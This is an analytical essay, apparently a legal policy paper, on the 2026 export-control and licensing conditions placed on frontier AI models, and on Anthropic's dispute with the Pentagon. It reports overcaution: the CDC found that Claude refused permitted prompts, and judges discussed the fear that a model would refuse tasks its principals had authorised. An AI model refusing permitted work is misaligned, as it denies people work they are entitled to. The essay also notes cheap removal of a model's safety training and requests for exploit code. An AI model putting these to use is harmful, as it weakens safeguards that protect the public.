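In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not go that far. The vote is only modest evidence of this, since the House may have wanted to remove doubt about what the law already covered, but it does not help Commerce's case.

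### The provisions Commerce cited

Lutnick cited a rule that restricts exports for use by the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the June 12 letter applied equally to civilians in other countries, such as Norway. Lutnick did not say how a military-intelligence service would use the models.

The same rule lets Commerce require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to such a service. The department would probably defend the order's breadth on this ground, since a spy can open an account in Oslo and Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" in his later letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But the argument has no obvious limit, because it would cover any online service that a foreign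 spy might find useful and that does not check its users' nationalities.

He also cited a part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This is a more natural basis for an order about a new AI model, and the statute specifically mentions telling a person that an export needs a licence. But interim controls still apply only to exports and transfers, so Commerce would have to show that access counts as one. A second weakness is that the provision covers technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. Kessler may be right about is-informed letters in general, but a challenger could reasonably question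 whether the process had identified Fable.

Commerce might have avoided some of this by adding the models to its list of controlled items. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Even with that entry, the department would have struggled to apply the controls to ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

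Sanctions law was another possibility. The Treasury administers sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But that statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of an is-informed letter. Commerce acts under a different statute, so it cannot rely on the broader reading that the Treasury gives its own powers.

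### The best case for the government

Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, and his argument avoids most of the questions about model weights. The export rules define "technology" to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items. If Fable gives someone in another country the information needed to build one, Anthropic has arguably exported technology, even though the model itself did not move. The argument does not depend on whether using a model is a release, because the user obviously receives the answer.

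This justifies controlling some answers. To justify banning all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that no narrower measure could stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein accepts that this depends on how well Anthropic's filters work. If they fail often, cutting off access might be the only dependable precaution. If they rarely fail, the government has barred millions of harmless answers to prevent a few harmful ones, which the company could have dealt with by improving the filter, as it later did.

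Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick did not write the order this way. He required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any answers or any controlled items they would help develop. The answers also did not exist yet, so banning access to them looks like banning potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. These are good objections to the letter of June 12, but they would be weaker against a second letter that named particular kinds of output, and Commerce has had time to draft one.

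A narrower order of that kind would also have been easier to obey, because Anthropic could have blocked the listed outputs for everyone and kept the rest of Fable running without finding out which users were foreign.

### What a court could review

A challenger could invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to show clear authority from Congress when it claims a power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal, partly because the environmental agency had found a sweeping new power in a rarely used provision. A challenger could make a similar argument about Commerce, because deciding who may use the leading AI models is a very significant power, and Rozenshtein notes that no one had previously used export controls to restrict access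 to one.

National security complicates the use of the major questions doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held that the emergency powers statute does not authorise tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A judge could likewise decide the June order's case on the ordinary meaning of the law, finding that answering a question is not an export, without considering how important AI is.

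It is harder to get a court to review the order. People who think a federal agency has acted unlawfully usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's actions under it from most of that statute, including its rules on public comment and judicial review.

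A challenger can still bring constitutional claims, such as those about free speech or the lack of a hearing. It can also argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or entirely outside its powers, but courts rarely accept this. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long, desperate throw in American football. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected one from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that wanted to get off a Commerce Department blacklist.

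Without the exemption, a customer who proved that GPT-5.5 could do everything in the Amazon report would have strong evidence that Commerce had acted arbitrarily by singling out Fable. In an *ultra vires* case, that proof would hardly matter, because the court would ask only whether the department had clearly exceeded its powers. Anthropic's best evidence would therefore have been of little use in court, which may help to explain why it negotiated.

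### Legion's lawsuit

One customer, Legion, sued over the order, filing *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington on June 23. Legion makes software for litigation lawyers and had built its product around Fable. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that the company is American but has software developers in Canada, so the order would have affected it even without the general shutdown.

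MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. That licence came from Anthropic and was no defence against the government. Legion therefore argued, among other claims, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which the emergency powers statute protects.

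The case ended before a judge could rule on those arguments. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the withdrawal, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). It might have tried to continue, because courts can still hear a case after the government stops the challenged conduct if it might well resume, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to do so. But Legion had its model back, and further litigation would have been expensive for a small company. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said afterwards that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The dismissal left Legion's objections untested, and Commerce would face the same ones if it sent a similar letter to another developer, which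 it can still do.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release on the same day that Lutnick partly cleared Mythos. Anthropic had faced a legal requirement and OpenAI only a request, but in both cases a limited number of organisations acceptable to the government got the model first.

OpenAI's group was the smaller of the two. Steptoe puts it at about 20 organisations, with no public list and no way to apply. A hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 could not find out how to qualify or whether officials had considered it. OpenAI went along with this but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

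The voluntary framework was supposed to create a regular process for these dealings. The Center for American Progress says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained, but the text was still secret in mid-October.

The Center for American Progress says secrecy would allow officials, for example, to treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and give it early access to a new model, while refusing the Democratic National Committee. The Democrats might never learn that their opponents had the model, and if they did, they would have no published criteria to use in contesting the decision. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened.

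## Conditions on use

A licence can limit who uses a model, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos. It can limit what the model will do, as Anthropic's filters did on Fable. It can also limit the purpose or place of use. The choice matters because licensors can detect some breaches much more easily than others.

| What the condition limits | Example | What would show a breach |
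|---|---|---|
| User | Only a security firm's 75 approved staff | Login records that show someone else using the account |
| Place | Only within the United States | Network addresses, or records of where a copy went |
| Function | No code that exploits software flaws | The model's output |
| Purpose | No fraudulent fundraising | What the user did with the output, or planned to do |

Function limits are the easiest to enforce over an API, because the provider can build them into the model or its filters and then check its logs for violations. User limits depend on identity checks, which usually happen when someone opens an account rather than with each request. Place limits are weaker, because users can easily disguise their network address.

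Limits on purpose are the hardest conditions to enforce, because the provider can't always tell from a text what it will be used for. A letter asking for donations to an earthquake appeal looks the same whether or not the charity exists, and the provider can't see the bank account that receives the money.

Developers' published policies mix these types. Eight of the 30 policies that Klyman compared barred legal, medical or financial advice, which a provider can look for in its logs. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, barred customers from automatically posting output where more than 100 people might see it. Evidence of such posting is on other companies' websites. Klyman also points out that a firm in a restricted industry may negotiate a private contract with looser terms. The public then wrongly assumes that the published policy covers everyone.

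### Passing terms down a chain

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a hosting company, which serves a medical software firm, which serves clinics. The developer has a contract only with the host, so it relies on flow-down clauses to carry its limits to the software firm and then to the clinics.

If a clinic breaks a limit, the developer usually can't sue it unless the clinic's own contract gives the developer that right. Instead, the developer has to press the host, which presses the software firm, which can cut the clinic off. Each company also sees only its own customers, so a useful flow-down clause has to require companies to report breaches back up the chain. Clinics may well object to that because their prompts contain patients' details.

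Some developers avoid the problem by limiting the number of parties between themselves and the end user. According to Klyman, the licence for Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates, forbade licensees to host the model through an API.

### Field-of-use limits in patent law

American courts have long ruled on how far a use limit follows a product. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The owner can therefore license the invention for one field and keep another for itself.

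The leading case on such limits is *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938). AT&T held patents on amplifiers. It licensed a manufacturer to make and sell them for private use, mainly in home radios, and reserved the commercial market, including cinemas, for its own subsidiaries. The manufacturer sold some to General Talking Pictures, which supplied sound equipment to cinemas, and both companies knew the licence did not allow the sale. The Supreme Court held that both had infringed the patents. The manufacturer had no authority to make the sale, so the buyer got no right to use the amplifiers.

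*Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) shows a limit on that power. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use each one only once and not to pass the empty cartridge to anyone but Lexmark. Impression Products acquired empty cartridges, refilled and resold them, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. The Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it, whatever the customer had promised. Lexmark could still sue its customers for breach of contract, but not Impression Products, which had made no such promise.

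The Court kept the 1938 rule but read it narrowly. A licensee that sells outside its licence passes on no rights. But if the licence requires the licensee to obtain a promise from each buyer, and the licensee does so, the sale is authorised and the patent owner has no patent claim against a buyer who later breaks the promise. This weakens flow-down clauses, because even when the licensee complies fully, the patent owner can rely only on contract.

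A developer could reply that it licenses copies of its weights rather than sells them, and the Court did distinguish licences from sales. This reply helps only if the developer holds a patent or copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. A company that downloads a model for free and keeps it indefinitely also looks much more like a buyer than a licensee.

### Peaceful-use conditions in nuclear trade

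Nuclear suppliers have tried to keep control of what they hand over. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States must have an agreement with a country before it exports reactors or significant amounts of nuclear fuel there. In a standard agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons, the recipient promises:

- to use nothing it receives for explosives or any other military purpose;
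- to get US consent before transferring any of it to someone else;
- to get US consent before enriching or reprocessing the material, since both can yield material for a bomb; and
- to accept international inspection of all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers.

The United States can demand its nuclear exports back if a recipient country tests a nuclear device or abandons inspections. Requiring consent to retransfer is stricter than a flow-down clause, because the supplier approves each new recipient itself instead of relying on the first one to pass on the terms.

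Experience with India explains much of this strictness. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for promises of peaceful use. The promises were vague, and nobody could check whether India kept them because international inspectors had no access to the reactor. India made plutonium there and used it in a 1974 test, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Congress responded in 1978 by requiring the wider inspections. When India refused them, the United States stopped supplying fuel for a power station at Tarapur, but France took over as the supplier, so the threat to cut off fuel lost much of its force.

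### Which model fits AI

Published weights are in much the same position as Lexmark's cartridges, because the developer cannot take them back and can enforce conditions on their use only through contract, if at all.

Even a function limit built into the weights may not last. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B using less than $200 of computing. They add that a developer's safety tests reveal little about the altered versions that others make, because nobody has to test those before using them.

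The nuclear model fits weights that go to a few known holders, such as a cloud company or a defence ministry. The developer could require consent for each transfer and inspect the servers. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so counting files would not reveal that a copy had been made. Inspectors would have to check who had been able to access the weights.

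API access also resembles nuclear trade, and in some ways gives the supplier stronger control. A customer depends on continuing supply, as a power station depends on fuel, and the provider can inspect the use and stop it. Unlike a reactor supplier, the provider never has to recover what it supplied. API access still has the weakness that France exposed, because a customer who loses one model can often switch to a competitor's.

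### Trusted access in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both use this control to give some customers functions that they withhold from others. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for Mythos, on April 7, 2026. According to Mondaq, its first members were a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, along with the US government. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release but gave these members access for defensive work.

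Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is more like an ordinary licensing system, since firms and individuals can apply and the entry requirements are public. OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, also offers vetted defenders less restrictive safeguards. In return, customers mainly give up privacy, since both companies are reluctant to give this access to anyone who wants no record kept of their prompts.

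Toh and Jain propose that public bodies run such tiers. Students could use modest models anonymously, while users of the most capable models would have to show who they are and why they need access. A developer could not get a powerful model into a more open tier merely by calling it educational.

### A researcher who works like an attacker

Condition U in the invented licence allows a developer to give advanced cyber functions only to vetted defenders. In one hypothetical case, a freelance researcher finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to transfer files. The program's maker ignores reports without a working demonstration, so the researcher asks a model to write code that exploits the flaw, then runs the code against a copy of the program on her own laptop. A criminal preparing to steal patient records would send the same request and get the same code.

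A function limit treats a researcher testing her own machine the same as a user who later attacks a hospital. A purpose limit separates them in principle, but the evidence appears only when the attack happens. Anthropic tells professional testers to test only systems whose owners have authorised it, and a firm with a client can produce the client's letter. The researcher has no client to provide one because she is testing her own machine.

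U therefore depends on vetting the person. The researcher can show identification and perhaps public credit for flaws she found earlier. But under Anthropic's current rules, an individual can reach only the lowest of the three tiers, so she may well get help understanding and repairing the flaw but not with the demonstration she needs.

U also binds the developer, not the researcher. An inspector could prove a breach by finding an unvetted user in the account records. But if a vetted researcher sells her code to a criminal, the hospital still loses its records even though the developer has fully complied with U.

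A developer could also lose permission to release its model by admitting one unvetted user, but would lose only a hundred subscriptions by turning away a hundred honest freelancers, so it would probably favour large firms with accreditations. U would be better if it required a reasonable vetting procedure rather than a perfect result, and gave rejected applicants written reasons and an appeal. The developer could also let freelancers run risky requests in a sealed test environment on its own servers, so that the code stays there until the program's maker has had time to fix the flaw.

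### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Governments are awkward licensees because they also make the rules. The most important dispute over a use condition so far is between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The military began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. It accessed them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, which had agreed to a special usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that this policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means warfare with weapons that kill without human control.

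Both conditions limited what the military could use the models for. Anthropic could not detect a breach because it could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the policy with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all of it except the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable but that it had three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The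 two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Formal notices followed on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

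### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. One excludes a company from contracts for military information systems, and the other could extend the exclusion to civilian agencies after a review, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Anthropic challenged the narrower designation in California and the broader one in Washington, D.C., and the two courts reached opposite results.

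In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the narrower designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, not at a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users can't inspect. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

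Lin found serious procedural faults too. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating the contract. Nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered a milder measure, such as ending the contract, which Amodei had offered to help with. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing.

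In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the broader designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial loss against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. On September 25, it upheld the designation two to one.

The second statute covers the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority took to include arranging or controlling it. Under that reading, a supplier's motives are irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Katsas did not disagree with the California ruling,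 because it concerned a different law. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

The two rulings describe Claude differently, but both descriptions can be true. Anthropic can't change a model already on military servers, as Lin emphasised, but it decides during training what the next model will refuse. Katsas's reasoning could therefore apply to other leading developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and any of them might end up in a dispute with the Pentagon over terms. However, the risk he fears looks easier to manage than the ruling suggests, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. Testing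 should reveal most refusals on ordinary tasks, though perhaps not every refusal in an unusual situation.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's complaint that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample to forecast from.

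Until the court acts, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The September ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

### The procurement clause

The Pentagon has also tried to prevent such disputes through its contracts. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Mondaq reports that the government separately proposed terms that would give it similar freedom with all the AI tools it buys. They were still a proposal in the summer.

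Such a clause lets the licensee decide what the licence may forbid, which is usually up to the developer. A developer that wants government business must give up its own limits on what its model may be used for, leaving the law as the only limit. The clause doesn't affect developers that don't sell to the government.

A promise to allow any lawful use might still leave function limits in place, because a model can refuse requests that its licence permits. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The refusals were unintended, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A clause covering only contract terms would not have helped the agency, but a clause prohibiting refusals could require a developer to retrain its model.

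Özden argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that compulsory retraining would be unconstitutional. Anthropic trains Claude on a written statement of values, so on this view forcing the company to instil different values resembles forcing a designer to create a website with a message she rejects. The argument is more relevant to compulsion under the Defense Production Act than to a procurement clause, which a developer can avoid by not bidding. It also assumes that only retraining would have satisfied the Pentagon, which is uncertain because much of the negotiation was about contract language.

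### Elected control and a seller's freedom

The government's best argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide how the country fights and whom it may watch, rather than Amodei, who is unelected. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

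Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming missile could not reasonably wait for the company to answer a call. This is a good reason to reject an exception that depends on a phone call, and perhaps to reject the limit itself. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

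The argument for Anthropic's position is that a seller may decline to sell. A seller that sets conditions is not governing its customers if they can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said the Pentagon had many other vendors. A developer also knows where its product fails, so its warnings about unsafe uses are useful even to a military.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the two limits would hardly have restricted it, but an official could sincerely reject both uses and still object to a supplier having the right to forbid them. Anthropic worried about surveillance that is legal only because the law is out of date, which Parnell's statement doesn't rule out.

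The principle that elected officials should be in control justifies the government's refusal to buy on Anthropic's terms, which Anthropic never disputed, but it does not justify ordering a company that makes aircraft parts to stop using Claude for its payroll. The government no longer defends that order in court. Keeping Claude out of contractors' military work is harder to judge, because the Pentagon can't easily avoid a supplier's limits on how its model is used if contractors build their products on that model.

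The argument that sellers are free to set their own terms is also weaker when buyers have no alternative. If all the leading developers insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon could not simply choose another vendor, and a few companies would in effect be setting military policy. Congress could then settle the question by writing the limit into law or overriding it.

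## Conditions to supply and put to work

Unlike limits on use, including the two that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over, a working condition requires a licensee to do something. Patent law has had such duties for well over a century. Its history is useful for AI because it shows how owners avoid these duties and what governments can do about it.

### The duty to work a patent

A patent usually gives its owner exclusive rights for 20 years. Governments accept the higher prices that follow because they want new products and industries. If the owner neither makes the invention nor lets anyone else make it, the public gets only the description in the patent. Many countries therefore used to require owners to make their inventions locally, and cancelled the patents of those who did not.

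That was hard on inventors who could not afford a factory in every country. The Paris Convention, a treaty dating from 1883, gradually replaced cancellation with a milder remedy. The current Article 5A, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 5*, allows countries to grant compulsory licences to prevent abuses of a patent, such as failure to work it. An applicant must wait until three years after the patent was granted or four years after the owner applied for it, whichever is later. The government must refuse the licence if the owner has legitimate reasons for not working the patent. It may cancel the patent only if compulsory licences would not have been enough, and it cannot start cancellation until two years after granting the first licence.

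The TRIPS agreement, which has bound members of the World Trade Organization since 1995, narrowed the duty further. Article 31 generally requires the applicant to seek a voluntary licence on reasonable terms first, though a government can waive this in an emergency. The owner must receive adequate payment, and the licensee must mainly supply the domestic market. Article 27 forbids discrimination between imported and locally made products. That seems to rule out a duty to manufacture locally, but TRIPS also incorporates Article 5A of the Paris Convention, which allows licences when a patent owner fails to work the patent. The United States challenged Brazil's local manufacturing rule in 2000, but the two countries settled before a panel ruled.

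### Natco v. Bayer

India's first compulsory licence under its modern patent law shows how these rules work. In March 2008 Bayer obtained an Indian patent on sorafenib, a drug for advanced liver and kidney cancer that it sold as Nexavar. The Bombay High Court's *Bayer Corporation vs Union Of India Through The Secretary* (2014) records that a month's treatment cost 280,428 rupees, then roughly $5,600. In December 2010 Natco, an Indian drug manufacturer, asked Bayer for a licence to sell it for less than 10,000 rupees. Bayer refused within three weeks. Natco waited until the patent was three years old, then applied to the Controller of Patents.

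Indian law allows a compulsory licence on any one of three grounds:

- the owner has not met the public's reasonable requirements;
- the public cannot get the invention at a reasonably affordable price; or
- nobody is working the invention in India.

In March 2012 the Controller found that all three applied. Bayer had supplied just over 2% of the patients who needed the drug, at a price few of them could pay, and it imported all of its stock.

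The Controller let Natco make and sell sorafenib for about 8,800 rupees a month, about 3% of Bayer's price, and ordered it to pay Bayer 6% of its net sales. Natco could not transfer the licence, and Bayer remained free to license others. According to domain-b's *Natco granted compulsory licence for Bayer's Nexavar* (2012), Natco also had to supply the drug free to at least 600 patients. The compulsory licence thus had its own supply conditions, so that Natco could not become another expensive supplier.

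Bayer objected that many patients already got the drug from Cipla, another Indian company. But Bayer was suing Cipla for infringement, and that supply would have ended if Bayer had won. The authorities counted only what Bayer had supplied. This was sensible because patients can't rely on a supply that the patent owner is trying to stop.

The most difficult question was what counts as working a patent. The Controller thought Bayer had to manufacture in India. An appeal tribunal disagreed in 2013. It held that imports could be enough if the patent owner showed it could not make the product in India, and that each case would depend on its facts. It upheld the licence anyway and raised the royalty to 7%. Bayer lost again in the Bombay High Court in July 2014, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

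The decision did not lead to many more licences. India rejected the next two applications, one because the applicant had not tried hard enough to get a voluntary licence and the other because the applicant had not shown an unmet need.

### March-in rights, radio spectrum and Bell Labs

The United States does not generally require patent owners to put their inventions to use, but it does require this for some inventions that taxpayers fund. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own what they invent with federal research money. The agency that funded the research can "march in" and have the invention licensed to someone else if, for example, the owner is not taking effective steps to bring it into use or is not meeting a health need. For more than four decades, no agency did this. In 2004, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rejected a petition over ritonavir, an HIV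 drug whose price Abbott had raised about fivefold. The NIH reasoned that patients could get the drug and that march-in was not a suitable way to control prices.

In 2010, patients with Fabry disease, a rare genetic disorder, petitioned the NIH because contamination at Genzyme's factory had left them on reduced doses. The NIH refused again. A new manufacturer would have needed years of testing and regulatory approval, so a licence would not have relieved the shortage.

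Officials can also use march-in rights as leverage. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Harvard that he was starting a march-in process over its patents, while the administration was fighting the university on many other issues.

Radio licences have more precise duties. An American operator with spectrum in the 600 MHz band must cover 40% of the people in its licence area within six years and 75% within twelve. In parts of the 700 MHz band, an operator that misses its final target loses only the areas it does not serve, so its existing customers are not cut off.

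A company can meet a precise licence target without achieving its purpose. In 2023 EchoStar's Dish network reported that its 5G signal reached more than 70% of Americans, as its licences required, but relatively few people used it. The Federal Communications Commission, which issues the licences, opened an inquiry in May 2025. Within four months EchoStar had agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for about $40 billion.

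Governments have also used compulsory licences to settle competition cases. In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary. AT&T settled in 1956 by agreeing to license all its existing patents, including those from its research arm, Bell Labs. Most American companies could use them without paying a royalty. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly but had to stay out of most other businesses.

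### Two studies of compulsory licensing

Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, tested whether compulsory licences encourage invention. They studied German-owned patents that the US government seized during the First World War and that American companies could license from 1919. Using nearly 130,000 chemical patents granted between 1875 and 1939, they compared 336 narrow fields in which American companies received at least one licence with several thousand in which no American company did. After the licensing began, patenting by American inventors grew about 20% more in the licensed fields.

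The effect was strongest in the 1930s, more than a decade after the first licences, probably because American companies needed time to learn what the German patents left out. High tariffs on imported dyes also helped American chemical companies in those years, although comparing fields within the same industry controls for much of the tariffs' effect.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, examined the 7,820 patents that AT&T opened in 1956. They matched each patent with others of the same age and technical class that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. They then counted later citations by other companies as a sign that those companies were building on the invention. In the first five years, citations to the AT&T patents rose by about 17% relative to the others, mainly because of young and small companies.

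There was no such increase in telephone equipment. AT&T still bought from its own subsidiary, so a rival with free access to the patents had hardly anyone to sell to. A similar problem could arise in AI if a developer had to license its model to a competitor but kept control of the cloud platform through which customers buy it.

Both studies are good evidence that opening existing patents can lead to more invention by others, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a duty to provide access to a model on the developer's servers. Many companies can use a patent at once without leaving less of it for the owner, whereas hospitals using a model take up chips that other customers would otherwise use. The hospitals also receive only the model's answers, so they would not learn to build models as American chemists learned to make dyes. The results are more relevant to a compulsory licence for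 model weights or training methods, though even then the licensee would need its own chips. Both studies also examine one-off events, so they cannot show how a permanent duty would affect investment in new models.

### Defenders and researchers

Early access for defenders is probably the easiest supply duty to justify. If hospitals and utilities can use a model with strong cyber skills some weeks before the public, they have a chance to repair flaws before attackers get the same help. Anthropic gave such access voluntarily with Project Glasswing, and the June executive order encourages it, but no hospital has a right to be included.

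Whoever drafts the duty would have to specify how long the head start lasts and who gets it. The first group should include software makers as well as hospitals, because a hospital that finds a flaw in its file-transfer program usually cannot fix it without the maker's help.

Researchers who test models mainly need protection from suspension and, for some tests, a version of the model without the usual filters. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith. Such a covenant would protect existing access without obliging developers to grant any.

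In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's protections, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only when their developers cooperate. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its recommendations, as summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, would require developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", and would allow a new regulator to delay a release or suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

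This would guarantee access for testers but not for users. A British hospital would get no right to buy a model, and the regulator could shut down one that the hospital already used. The power would also have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but a developer might then release its model there later or not at all. The European Commission, which oversees a much larger market, already has power under the EU's AI Act to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation.

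### Allied access and conflicting orders

America's allies have the most obvious reason to want a guarantee. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations to Project Glasswing, and the European Union was pressing for its major companies to get access. The White House refused to allow the expansion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. He doubts that the White House had the legal authority to refuse, but Anthropic complied.

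Hendrix (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that many allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when Commerce's June order cut off their access. Soon afterwards, a British parliamentary science committee warned that the UK risked losing access "at the whim of its partners", as Wired-Gov's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* reports.

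After Lutnick withdrew the order, Anthropic and the administration resumed plans to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos but already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In July, Stanciuc observed in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) that Washington still decided which NATO members could use the models most capable of cyber operations. In October, Conner wrote that it was unclear whether the administration's unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

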